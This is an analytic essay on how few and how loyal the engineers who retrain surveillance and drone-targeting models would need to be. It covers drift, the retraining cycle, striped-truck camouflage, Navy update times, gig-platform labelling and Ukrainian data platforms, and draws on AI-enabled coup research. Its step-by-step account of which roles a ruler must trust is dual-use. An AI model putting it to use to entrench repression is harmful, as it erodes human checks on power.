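# How small and how loyal a machine-learning team would a ruler need to keep automated surveillance and targeting working?

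## What is the retraining team, and why would a ruler still depend on it?

Police forces and armies use software to find or identify people, vehicles and objects in camera images and other sensor data, so that officers or weapons can act against them. "Coercive perception system" is a general name for such software, including the face-recognition networks in city streets and the target recognisers on some drones. Each relies on a machine-learning model, a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. To train a model to recognise trucks, engineers supply many labelled pictures of trucks rather than writing rules for what a truck looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model's output mostly agrees with the labels.

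A model of this kind tends to lose accuracy when its input images stop resembling those in its training set. This can happen, for example, when cities buy new cameras, people change their appearance or an enemy repaints his vehicles. Engineers call this problem "drift". The usual remedy is retraining, which means adjusting the model's parameters again using newly labelled data. The retraining team is the group of engineers who can change the model, approve the new version and install it. A ruler who relies on the software also relies on them, though how soon he would need them depends on how fast the model loses accuracy.

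### What the model does and what an officer sees

Moscow has nearly 300,000 surveillance cameras linked to biometric databases, according to Infobae's *Vigilancia centralizada* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. The Russian company NtechLab supplied face-recognition software when the city launched the network on a large scale in January 2020. The software finds a face in the frame, compares it with a database and notifies the police, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest*. The company said that only law enforcement officials make the final identification.

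A face-recognition model turns each face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person. The software measures the distance between the template from the camera and each template on the watchlist, and sends an alert if any distance is below a set threshold.

The officer usually sees only the camera image, the watchlist photograph and a location, on a phone or a control-room screen, and then goes to look for the person. Sometimes the match is wrong. Infobae reports that in April 2026 police at a railway terminal in St Petersburg stopped a rock musician whom the system had confused with a wanted Ukrainian public figure. They checked his face, pulled his hair in case it was a wig, and let him go. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* (2021), Sergey Mezhuyev describes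 being detained, searched and fingerprinted over a false match in the Moscow metro in October 2020. The police could correct the error in each case, but nothing an officer does at a station changes how the model turns faces into numbers.

Adding a new person to the watchlist doesn't change the model either. In this process, called enrolment, an operator uploads a photograph, the existing model computes a template, and the system stores it. A clerk with an hour's instruction could do it, so a ruler who decides tonight to hunt a new opponent can have the face on the watchlist by morning without asking the engineers. He needs them when the model begins to fail, or when opponents find a way around it. Dmitry Markov, who heads the Russian vendor VisionLabs, gives a commercial example in Biometric Update's *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life*. He says fraudsters increasingly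 attack biometric systems with deepfakes, and the defences are evolving in response.

### One retraining cycle

On a battlefield, the opponent adapts faster and on purpose. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that in 2026 Russian forces began painting military trucks with vivid stripes to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. One of these drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator picks out an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone dives at it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks unlike anything in the training images. He said a human can easily spot the disguise, but the model would need retraining on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy also expected the stripes to make detection less reliable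 if the drone's database didn't include them. Both men were making predictions rather than reporting test results.

If they are right, the engineers have to go through an eight-step retraining cycle. The division of labour below is ordinary engineering practice, though each army or vendor will arrange the jobs somewhat differently.

The cycle starts when drone crews and intelligence analysts gather footage of striped trucks, which a data engineer moves into shared storage. Most of the footage is useless because it shows empty road or the same truck from the same angle for half a minute. An engineer selects the frames worth keeping, especially those the current model gets wrong. Annotators then label these frames by drawing a box around each vehicle and recording what it is. Labelling has traditionally taken more people than any other step, and civilian firms often pay contractors to do it.

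Next, a machine-learning engineer trains the new version, usually starting from the current parameters because training from scratch would discard what the model has already learned. For each batch of images, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the labels. It then works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves each one a small step that way. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η sets the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The engineer uses judgement in choices such as how many old pictures to mix with the new ones, because a model trained only on striped trucks may get worse at recognising plain green ones.

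An engineer then tests the new version on labelled images that played no part in training and counts two kinds of error: trucks it missed, and other things it identified as trucks. As an example of the danger in false detections, De Cubber told RFE/RL that an army that trains a recogniser on military buses doesn't want it to pick out school buses. In a face-recognition network, the same errors let wanted people walk past unnoticed and lead police to stop innocent people. If a network checked a million faces a day and raised a false alert for only one in 100,000, police would have ten wrong people to stop every day.

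Somebody then has to approve the new version. This may be the head of engineering at the vendor and, on the customer's side, an officer who signs for the delivery. A deployment engineer installs it by copying a file of parameters to the city's servers or to the drones. Ideally, the file has a cryptographic signature that lets each device reject files from anyone else. Operations engineers then compare the software's flags with what crews and officers found on the ground, and the failures go into the next round of data collection.

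By then the target may have changed again. Humphreys expected this, and RFE/RL noted a Russian truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern different from the earlier stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, said both sides were continuously adapting.

### Users and maintainers

Far more people use an automated surveillance or targeting system than can change it. When Moscow's network had up to 200,000 cameras, some 16,000 government employees, intelligence officers and police could call up its footage, according to East-West Digital News' *In Moscow, 200,000 cameras with advanced facial recognition software*. The people who maintain the network work elsewhere, for vendors such as NtechLab and for the city's IT department, which manages the centre that stores the data. Press reports give figures for cameras, regions and arrests, but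 the number of engineers is much harder to find.

The spread of NtechLab's software suggests why that headcount could be low. Its chief executive said in October 2023 that the system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, as VSquare reported. By 2026 the figure had reached 77, according to www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026), which describes the company as a key asset of the state corporation Rostec. These are promotional numbers, and they don't measure how heavily each region uses the software. But the pattern is plausible, because each new region needs trained operators, police to send out and technicians to connect the cameras, though not necessarily more model engineers. Copying a file of parameters takes almost no work, and one improved version can go to every customer.

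Annotators and drone crews are not part of the retraining team either. They supply data to the engineers but cannot deploy a new version of the model.

### Why the number of people matters

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression, which gives those people some hold over the ruler. The political scientist Henry Thomson calls this a Faustian pact. In *Watching the Watchers*, he writes that autocrats rely on secret police to eliminate their opponents, and that these police are also an inherent threat to the autocrats.

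*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work, describes two ways a security apparatus restrains a government. First, soldiers and police may overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Second, an individual officer or a whole organisation can refuse a particular order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints, since it can take over much of the apparatus's work and make the rest of the apparatus more powerful.

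Overthrowing a government takes weapons and numbers, or at least enough of both that standing aside would affect the outcome. To have power through refusal, people only need jobs that the ruler cannot quickly fill with someone else. A dozen engineers command no troops, so any power they have must come almost entirely from refusal. That power lasts no longer than the replacement time, which is the period a ruler needs to restore the work after the team stops, leaves or is dismissed.

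Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a broad workforce for the economy, which spreads power through society. They write that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power" throughout history. AI systems that obey one person would remove this check, because a ruler could use them to replace people whose loyalty he has to earn.

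In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described how rulers ordinarily depend on other people's cooperation. A leader gathering power needs justifications that supporters can rally behind, which makes it difficult to seize power openly. The leader also has to work through officials with some ethical standards, who may not want to support really awful surveillance. Davidson cites Ghana as a place where a military regime lost this cooperation, because discontent spread so widely that power returned to a more democratic government.

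This argument needs two qualifications before it is applied to cameras and drones. First, *AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI that surpasses top human experts and, in the extreme case, controls robots that fully replace soldiers. The paper says explicitly that these capabilities are far beyond those of its own time. A face matcher only shows the police where to look, and human officers still make the arrest and can refuse to. Second, a ruler who needs many people gives them the chance to refuse, but they may not take it. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed an enormous staff, and for decades it had one that did the work.

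*The Digital Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, makes an earlier version of the argument and also uses the Stasi as its comparison. By 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees and, on some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. The article also cites a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, which implies roughly 240,000 spies and must rest on a narrower count. On either count, few dictatorships could match the Stasi. The ratio was 1 to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and 1 to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré. *The Digital Dictators* argues that digital surveillance lets autocrats watch more people with "far fewer resources", because software can read messages and follow people's movements without being paid.

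Moscow's figures support them, at least on watching. In 2017 the city had 170,000 cameras and kept recordings for five days, so it held about 20 million hours of video at any time. Artem Ermolaev, then head of its IT department, said that police officers alone could not possibly process so much, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow upgrading CCTV cameras with facial recognition capabilities*. An officer who watches eight hours a day gets through 40 hours in five days, so viewing everything once would have taken half a million officers, about five times as many people as the Stasi employed and more than any city would have hired. The software made possible surveillance that no human staff could have provided, which is a larger change than cutting the cost of the old kind.

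Automation does not replace people in every part of repression. In the data that Kendall-Taylor and colleagues analysed, dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killing. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with software finding people for human agents to act against.

In their best-known line on staffing, they write that aspiring dictatorships can buy the technologies, "train a small group of officials in how to use them" and be ready to go. Those officials use the software, but the article does not say who keeps it accurate after the sale. Most of its examples are imports. Huawei had deployed surveillance technology in over a dozen authoritarian states, and American firms had exported face recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An importing government that leaves maintenance to the supplier relies on a few engineers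 abroad, whom it can neither promote nor arrest, instead of thousands of informants at home. A ruler who dislikes that will want the engineers under his own control, and Vladimir Putin has called for Russia to develop AI without depending on the West.

As software takes over more of the labelling, training and testing, the retraining team can shrink too, and each remaining engineer can do more damage by leaving or cheating. How few people could keep the surveillance and targeting systems working, and how strictly would the ruler have to vet them? Could so small a team check his power by refusing to work, and so stop or materially delay what he wants done? Or could he capture the team, securing the engineers' obedience through pay, privilege, fear or careful selection and replacing those who refuse?

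## How long would the system keep working if nobody retrained it?

If the retraining team walked out, the cameras and drones would work the next day as they had the day before. The model's parameters are already on the servers and the aircraft, and they stay the same until somebody installs new ones. Accuracy falls only as the scenes the cameras and drones record change. The engineers' leverage over a ruler therefore depends on how long the model stays accurate enough to be useful and how long he would need to replace them. If he can resume retraining before the model becomes too inaccurate to use, the walkout does him little harm.

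How fast a model gets worse depends mostly on how easily its targets can change their appearance. Soldiers can repaint a truck in a day or so, but few people can change the shape of their face, and someone on a watchlist may not know he has a reason to try.

### Trucks with new paint

The striped Russian trucks are a recent example of a fast change. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by 1 June 2026 photographs showed the stripes and the swirls on Ural and KAMAZ trucks. Both patterns covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres, and the painters may have only added white to the standard dark green.

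Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", or outside the range of the training images. During training, a recogniser learns whatever visual features best separate trucks from everything else, such as a large patch of green or the outline of a cab against a road. It combines these features into a score, and the drone's software flags an object only if the score is above a threshold. Stripes break up the green and add sharp edges where no truck in the training set had them, so the score can fall below the threshold even though the truck's shape hasn't changed. A month later, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, used the term "brittleness" for this reliance on very specific features.

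Humphreys expected any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life", since retraining on pictures of it should defeat it, but the fix lasts only until the next pattern. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, raised a similar problem with aircraft that had tyres laid across their wings, which many vision models failed to recognise as aircraft. According to Newdick, she worried that programmers could spend a huge amount of time on such a problem and gain very little once a new pattern arrived.

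It is unclear how much the paint has reduced the drones' accuracy. Newdick points out that infrared cameras may not be affected, especially at longer wavelengths, and that the stripes make a truck much easier for a human to spot. Engineers could also train a drone to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. The effect depends on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also hides the truck's heat, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a comment published by the British defence institute RUSI.

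A drone can still fly and hit targets when its target-recognition software is failing. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike, and crews can look for trucks by eye, as they did before they had the software. They would mainly lose time. With good software, one operator might oversee several drones at once, but without it somebody has to watch each video feed. An army whose engineers walked out would therefore need more drone operators, or would find fewer trucks with the operators it had.

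### How quickly can engineers catch up?

Retraining helps only if the engineers finish before the enemy changes his appearance again. Some public figures on how long retraining takes come from Project AMMO, a US Navy programme for finding mines on the seabed. Underwater drones scan the bottom with sonar and cameras, and a recognition model picks out shapes that could be mines. Sailors used to go through the footage themselves to tell fish traps from explosives, and they still review the images the drones send them.

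A model used at sea can become less accurate when the terrain changes, even without an enemy. Nick Ksiazek, a Marine Corps major, led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. He told Bloomberg in 2024 that identifying an object on sand differs from identifying it on rock or among debris, so a model often needs rapid retraining for new terrain. His colleague Alex Campbell said the model also has to keep up with changes in the enemy's tactics.

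Before the project, the Navy took about six months to get a new version of a model onto its drones. Retraining took 12 months, according to its contractor Domino Data Lab. Part of the delay was unrelated to machine learning. According to the company's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the Navy had tied software updates to the hardware's maintenance schedule, and crews had to take a drone out of the water to install a new model. They can now send the model remotely when the drone surfaces.

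The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began working on this in 2022. They chose five companies from 30 proposals and gave them prototype agreements, with each company supplying part of a pipeline for tracking, changing and redeploying models, as Verdict (2024) reported. Domino provided the platform that joined the parts together, and the other four companies were Arize AI, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Arize built monitoring tools that group similar data so that developers can spot new kinds of target sooner, according to DIU's *Arize Ai*. Three contractor teams worked on the platform, and access controls kept their data separate. The Navy also had its own machine-learning developers. In an exercise in autumn 2023, they collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent the updated versions back to the operators.

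Ksiazek told Bloomberg that deployment time had fallen from six months to less than a week with the new cycle. DIU announced that a model update took a few days, according to Verdict. DIU ran the project and had an interest in its success, but it wasn't selling the software.

The remaining figures come from companies that supplied the Navy. In June 2024 Domino Data Lab (2024) announced that retraining had gone "from months to weeks". Its full press release, which Defense and Munitions carried, gave two weeks for deployment and two weeks for retraining. A later customer story, Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, contains almost the same sentence but gives six days for both, without explaining the change. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* is consistent with the shorter figure, since a 97% cut from six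 months leaves between five and six days. Officials have backed the claim that the Navy can install an update within a week or so. The claim that retraining takes six days where it once took a year comes only from Domino.

The Navy has kept paying for the system. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reports that it gave Domino $16.5 million in 2025. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports that a contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, when the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz in a week rather than a year. His claim was a sales pitch about a hypothetical move, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately available to comment.

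When the Navy updated its models once or twice a year, the engineers could have stopped work for three months and perhaps nobody at sea would have noticed. A navy that really does retrain every six days would miss 14 updates in 12 weeks, so it relies more on its engineers staying at work. But the pipeline probably also makes them quicker to replace, because a newcomer takes over a working system instead of building one. The shared platform on which Ukraine lets developers train military models may do the same. Project AMMO's one staffing figure, missions with ten fewer sailors, is about the people who use the software, so we can't tell from it how many engineers a navy needs.

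### Why a face-recognition network lasts longer

Police can use a face-recognition model for much longer without retraining it. They can enroll new people without retraining, so the model only has to handle changes in people's faces and in the pictures of them.

Adult faces change slowly, and current software tolerates a good deal of change. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from developers around the world. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) described an experiment on himself. He added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. The photographs that ranked him first with a high score included one taken 17 years later, in 2021, and one with his head turned 90 degrees. A few others failed or matched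 only weakly. This demonstration used one man's face, so it doesn't establish an error rate, but it suggests that a template can remain useful for many years.

Ageing does cause some errors. NIST (2021) includes a table of how often algorithms miss a person as the time between two photographs grows, and NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to long-run ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. Grother still listed all three in 2026, along with children's faces. The intervals are long, though. Results in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* show that NIST scores some photographs taken more than ten or 12 years apart as separate categories. A police clerk can also enrol a newer photograph without an engineer's help, perhaps from a renewed identity card or a recent arrest.

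A ruler who keeps an old model mostly loses the improvement a new one would have brought. Grother gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. He advises agencies to replace their algorithms regularly. The gains can be large even over a short period. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors on border photographs in NIST's test than the one it submitted in 2025. But the 2025 version has not become worse. A police force that kept it would catch about as many people as before, and its officers would have no obvious sign that they were missing anyone.

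Accuracy can also drop suddenly if a city buys cheap cameras or mounts them too high. Grother says that face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of conditions that includes head angle, lighting, image sharpness and how much of the face is visible. Many images from such cameras may fall outside this range. Very small, blurred images can produce a high score for the wrong person, and as a head turns away from the camera, the software both misses more people and confuses more of them with others. These errors would appear as soon as the cameras were switched on and then stay at about the same level. Technicians could reduce them without changing the model's parameters, by moving the cameras, rejecting poor images or raising the match threshold, which the system's owner sets.

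Masks are harder to deal with, because they remove part of the information the model uses. If many people began covering their faces, accuracy would drop at once. Moving a camera wouldn't help, and the police would probably want a version trained on covered faces.

Software that detects fraud in face recognition can also go out of date quickly. Some of it looks for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can travel on one passport. A detector that examines only the passport picture can be effective if it was trained on morphs made with the same program. Grother warns that such detectors don't generalise to methods they have not seen, so a forger may get past one by using a new program. Comparing the passport picture with a live photograph of the traveller generalises better, because the software can check identity instead of looking for traces of a particular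 program.

### People who hide what they think

Retraining may not solve one problem with the software a ruler uses to judge what people say. Rulers knew a version of this problem long before AI. If they punish dissent, people stop saying what they think, and the rulers can no longer tell how unpopular they are. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) gives this as the reason some authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

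The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that machine learning mostly doesn't get rulers out of this difficulty. He called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. A censorship model learns from examples of what people write. Under repression, people write less of what the censor wants to find, so the training data contain less information and the model performs worse. Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China, and found that accuracy fell as prior censorship and repression increased. It fell further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought.

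Yang's 2025 conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, repeats the argument under a new name, the "authoritarian data problem". It reports that more data does not easily fix the problem, although data from freer countries can help. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly suggests that governments might train their models on posts from platforms such as X and Facebook. It also describes how Chinese users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones to get past censors. In an extreme case in November 2022, people protesting against China's Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that these signalled dissent without any forbidden words for a censor to find.

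Yang's evidence is about text, and it applies only partly to cameras, which can recognize a citizen's face even if he hides his opinions. The dilemma would matter more for software that tries to predict from messages or movements who is about to protest. In quiet times, the engineers who retrain that software may add little because the data they need doesn't exist, so a ruler might not miss them much. In a crisis, people start to speak openly, the old model makes more mistakes, and the ruler badly wants a better one. A refusal to retrain would hurt him most then, provided the engineers could still improve the model despite Yang's finding about additional data.

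### A worked example

The longer replacement takes, the more detections the system loses. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an enemy changes his vehicles' appearance every four weeks, and that each change removes 10% of the detections the drones could still make. If each change removes a share s, the share of the original detections left after n changes is (1 − s)ⁿ. After 12 weeks and three changes, 0.9³, or 73%, remain. After 24 weeks and six changes, 0.9⁶, or 53%, remain.

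The table compares this with a faster and a slower battlefield, and with a face-recognition network that loses 2% of its correct matches a year.

| Assumed loss | Left after 12 weeks | Left after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Drones: 10% every four weeks | 73% | 53% |
| Drones: 30% every four weeks | 34% | 12% |
| Drones: 10% every eight weeks | 90% | 73% |
| Faces: 2% a year | 99.5% | 99.1% |

Whether the engineers have any leverage over the ruler depends on how much loss he can accept and how quickly he can replace them. Suppose his commanders can manage with 60% of the original detections. If the drones lose 10% of their remaining detections with each four-weekly change, they fall below that level at the fifth change, in week 20. A ruler who can replace the team in 12 weeks avoids this, but one who needs 24 weeks spends the last four with drones that his commanders consider inadequate.

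Doubling the replacement time from 12 to 24 weeks would also more than quadruple the total number of missed targets, if targets appear at a steady rate. Over the first 12 weeks, the drones would miss about 10% of the targets they would otherwise have found, and over the full 24 weeks about 22%.

New engineers also have to complete a retraining cycle before anything improves. At the speeds claimed for Project AMMO, this adds between six days and two weeks. With something like the Navy's old six-month deployment process, a 12-week replacement time would become a 38-week gap, and the drones would be down to 39% before the first new version reached them.

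The calculation assumes that the losses compound, with each new disguise hiding a tenth of whatever the model could still find. That would be too pessimistic for the ruler if the enemy painted swirls over the stripes on the same trucks, because the new disguise would replace the old one, and too optimistic if a single disguise hid most of the fleet. Four weeks is also a guess. Photographs of the two Russian patterns appeared within days of each other, but nobody knows how long it would take to repaint thousands of trucks.

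For the face-recognition network, the choice between 12 and 24 weeks hardly matters. At 2% a year, it would take about 25 years to fall to 60%. The ruler could spend a year looking for new engineers, or get his next version from another supplier if, like Moscow, he has dealt with more than one. The engineers' absence would hurt him only if something sudden happened in the meantime, such as protesters covering their faces in large numbers.

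## Which steps still need people, and which of them must be trusted?

By 2026 software could do at least part of every step in the retraining cycle, from gathering footage to checking how a new model performs in the field. Some of the people who remain pose more risk to a ruler than others. An engineer who can install a new model on every drone in an army could make them all perform worse in an afternoon, while a labeller who draws a careless box around a truck spoils one picture among thousands.

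How far a ruler must trust someone depends on how much damage that person could do and whether anyone else would notice in time. Whether the person must know what the system is for is a separate question. Someone who decides whether a new model is good enough has to know, but someone who copies an approved file to a server doesn't. The table applies these tests to a well-equipped army or police force in 2026. "Loyal" means the person won't secretly sabotage the work or withhold it at a bad moment.

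| Step | How far software does it | What a person still does | Must know the purpose? | Must be loyal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Mostly, once cameras and drones upload to shared storage | Flies the drone, repairs broken feeds | Usually knows anyway | Somewhat, because the footage is secret |
| Selecting | Largely: software can rank the frames that confuse the model | Decides which weakness the new data should fix | Yes | Somewhat |
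| Labelling | Partly: software proposes labels | Corrects them and labels unfamiliar objects | No | No, if others check the labels |
| Training | Almost entirely, for a routine update | Sets the goal, looks into failed runs | Only roughly | Yes, because hidden faults are hard to find |
| Testing | Scoring is automatic | Chooses the test images, studies the mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Approving | Very little | Decides which errors are acceptable | Yes | Yes |
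| Installing | Copying is automatic | Controls the key that authorises the new file | No | Yes, more than anyone |
| Monitoring | Software counts errors and raises alarms | Works out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Yes | Yes |

The entries are judgements rather than measurements, and a poorer force would have more people doing each step by hand.

### Paying strangers to label

Labelling takes the most people, and it is also slow and expensive. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer known as "Walrus", who builds drone software for Ukraine's National Guard, said the real difficulty was having enough properly labelled and cleaned data. He called this, along with training the model, "the most expensive and time consuming part" of building a good one.

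Labelling is also the step that a ruler can most safely give to people who don't know what they are working on. Between 2019 and 2023, NtechLab and Tevian, another of Moscow's face-recognition suppliers, had data labelled through Toloka, a website then owned by the Russian technology group Yandex, where people do small tasks for small payments. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* reports that workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done tasks for the two companies.

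In some tasks, workers supplied new pictures. NtechLab offered $0.50 for five photographs to people of "Afro, Latino, Asian" ethnicity, apparently because face-recognition software tends to do worse on faces that aren't white. Tevian's tasks dealt with "liveness", which means telling a real person from a photograph or video. In other tasks, workers labelled footage. NtechLab asked them to draw rectangles around bodies in images from a gym's security camera, which seemed to show a dance class for young girls. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* also describes tasks in which workers watched short clips and recorded what the person was doing.

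The workers could usually see which company had ordered a task, but they learned little about its purpose. One Indian worker was troubled when he heard that his NtechLab tasks might have contributed to political surveillance. A former Toloka worker in Kenya tried to find out who was receiving photographs of his face but got no satisfactory answer. The Russian human rights group OVD-Info counted 141 people whom police detained preventively in 2022 with the help of face-recognition cameras.

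The investigation shows that these workers supplied training data to companies that sold software to Moscow. It doesn't link specific tasks to specific models on the city's cameras, and NtechLab said in 2023 that the Moscow metro no longer used its software. Toloka called the two companies' volume of work "immaterial" while it was moving Russian clients to a separate platform. Even so, the two face-recognition companies clearly found it practical to give part of their training work to strangers abroad.

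The arrangement was also hard to disrupt from outside. The European Union sanctioned both companies in July 2023, but a screen recording found by reporters shows someone doing an NtechLab task on a phone that briefly displayed headlines from that September. In December Yandex began moving its Russian clients to a new service, Yandex Tasks, and in 2024 confirmed that it was still working with NtechLab. Labellers who knew the purpose and refused would have had little effect, because someone else would have taken the task.

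A vendor doesn't need loyal labellers because it can compare their answers. It can also mix in pictures whose correct labels it already knows and drop workers who get them wrong. Suppose each labeller is right 90% of the time and three of them label the same picture. The majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. With five labellers, this rises to 99.1%. The calculation assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If a truck is disguised in a way that none of them has seen, all five may give the same wrong answer, and somebody who knows the vehicle has to correct them.

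Armies can't put most of their footage on a public website, since it could reveal where they operate and what they are looking for. They can still hire outsiders to label it and require them to keep it secret. In September 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, invited bids for a labelling contract called Sequoia. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. The labels support projects including Maven, which uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in military imagery.

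A year later NGA gave the contract to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. The labels will help software find targets of interest in the huge quantity of imagery collected by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* (2025). NGA doesn't have to spend the full amount, but if it did so evenly, it would pay about $100 million a year. It posted the full request for bids on a classified site, so at least some of the people involved must be able to handle secrets. A ruler would need more loyalty than that from someone who installs models, because colleagues can check the boxes a labeller draws before they affect anything.

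### What automatic labelling has changed

Large vision models have made much of this work faster. They learn from very large, varied collections of images, so they can often outline an object that nobody trained them to find. Meta's Segment Anything, released in 2023, outlines an object when the user clicks on it. A version from late 2025 accepts a short phrase, such as "red truck", and outlines everything that seems to match. The labeller then corrects the outlines instead of drawing each one. In video, software can follow an object from frame to frame, which helps because half a minute of footage at 30 frames a second contains 900 nearly identical pictures.

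Having software draw the boxes could save a lot of time. If a person takes 30 seconds to draw the boxes on one frame, 10,000 frames take 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. If software draws them and a person takes three seconds to check each frame, the job takes a little over eight hours. These times are assumptions and suit pictures that the software usually labels correctly. A developer can go further and have a large, slow model on a server label all the pictures used to train a small, fast model for the drone.

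Automatic labelling works less well for new objects, which are often the reason for retraining. If a large model doesn't recognise a striped truck as a truck, it will leave it unlabelled. If nobody notices, the smaller model trained on those labels will learn to ignore striped trucks too. Someone has to find and label enough examples by hand before software can label the rest, so automatic labelling mainly removes the repetitive work.

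Government buyers still pay people to label data. Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* reported that the winner of the Sequoia contract would use "manual inputs" to label data, and NGA awarded the contract more than two years after the image-segmentation model Segment Anything came out. We don't know from this how much software the labellers use, or how many labellers NGA would have needed without it.

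### Training on someone else's data

Shared platforms also reduce the work, because one organisation collects and labels footage for all the companies instead of each doing its own. Ukraine has built two such platforms during its war with Russia.

Avengers Labs belongs to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, whose Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies built it. The same team developed DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Avengers Labs holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Most of the data comes directly from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more. It considers a dataset of this size and quality "virtually impossible for private companies to build".

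The ministry used the same data to train a detector that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's account, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A detector can find more targets by flagging more objects, so the 70% figure alone doesn't show how good it is.

Developers can train models on this data but "cannot copy or extract the data itself", Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said in United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. A company's engineers submit their training and testing code to the platform, which runs it on the footage. The platform follows NIST's security guidelines, and outside firms audit it every year.

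Brave1 Dataroom, the other platform, has concentrated on software for interceptor drones. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, collected in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Two ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute created the Dataroom with the American software company Palantir. It runs on Palantir's software, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* notes, so this part of Ukraine's retraining work depends on a foreign supplier.

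Ukraine is giving foreign partners access to its data. In March 2026 the defence minister announced that allies could use it to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). In August the British government signed an agreement that should make it the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*). A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain might use the data to identify targets and support decisions (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026).

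A platform like this makes each company easier for a ruler to replace. If one vendor's engineers leave, another vendor can submit its own code and train on the same labelled footage the next day. But the people who run the platform become harder to replace, because a hundred companies could all depend on the same few of them. They decide which frames go in, what the labels mean and which companies get access. If they stopped adding new footage, every company's models would start to go out of date together.

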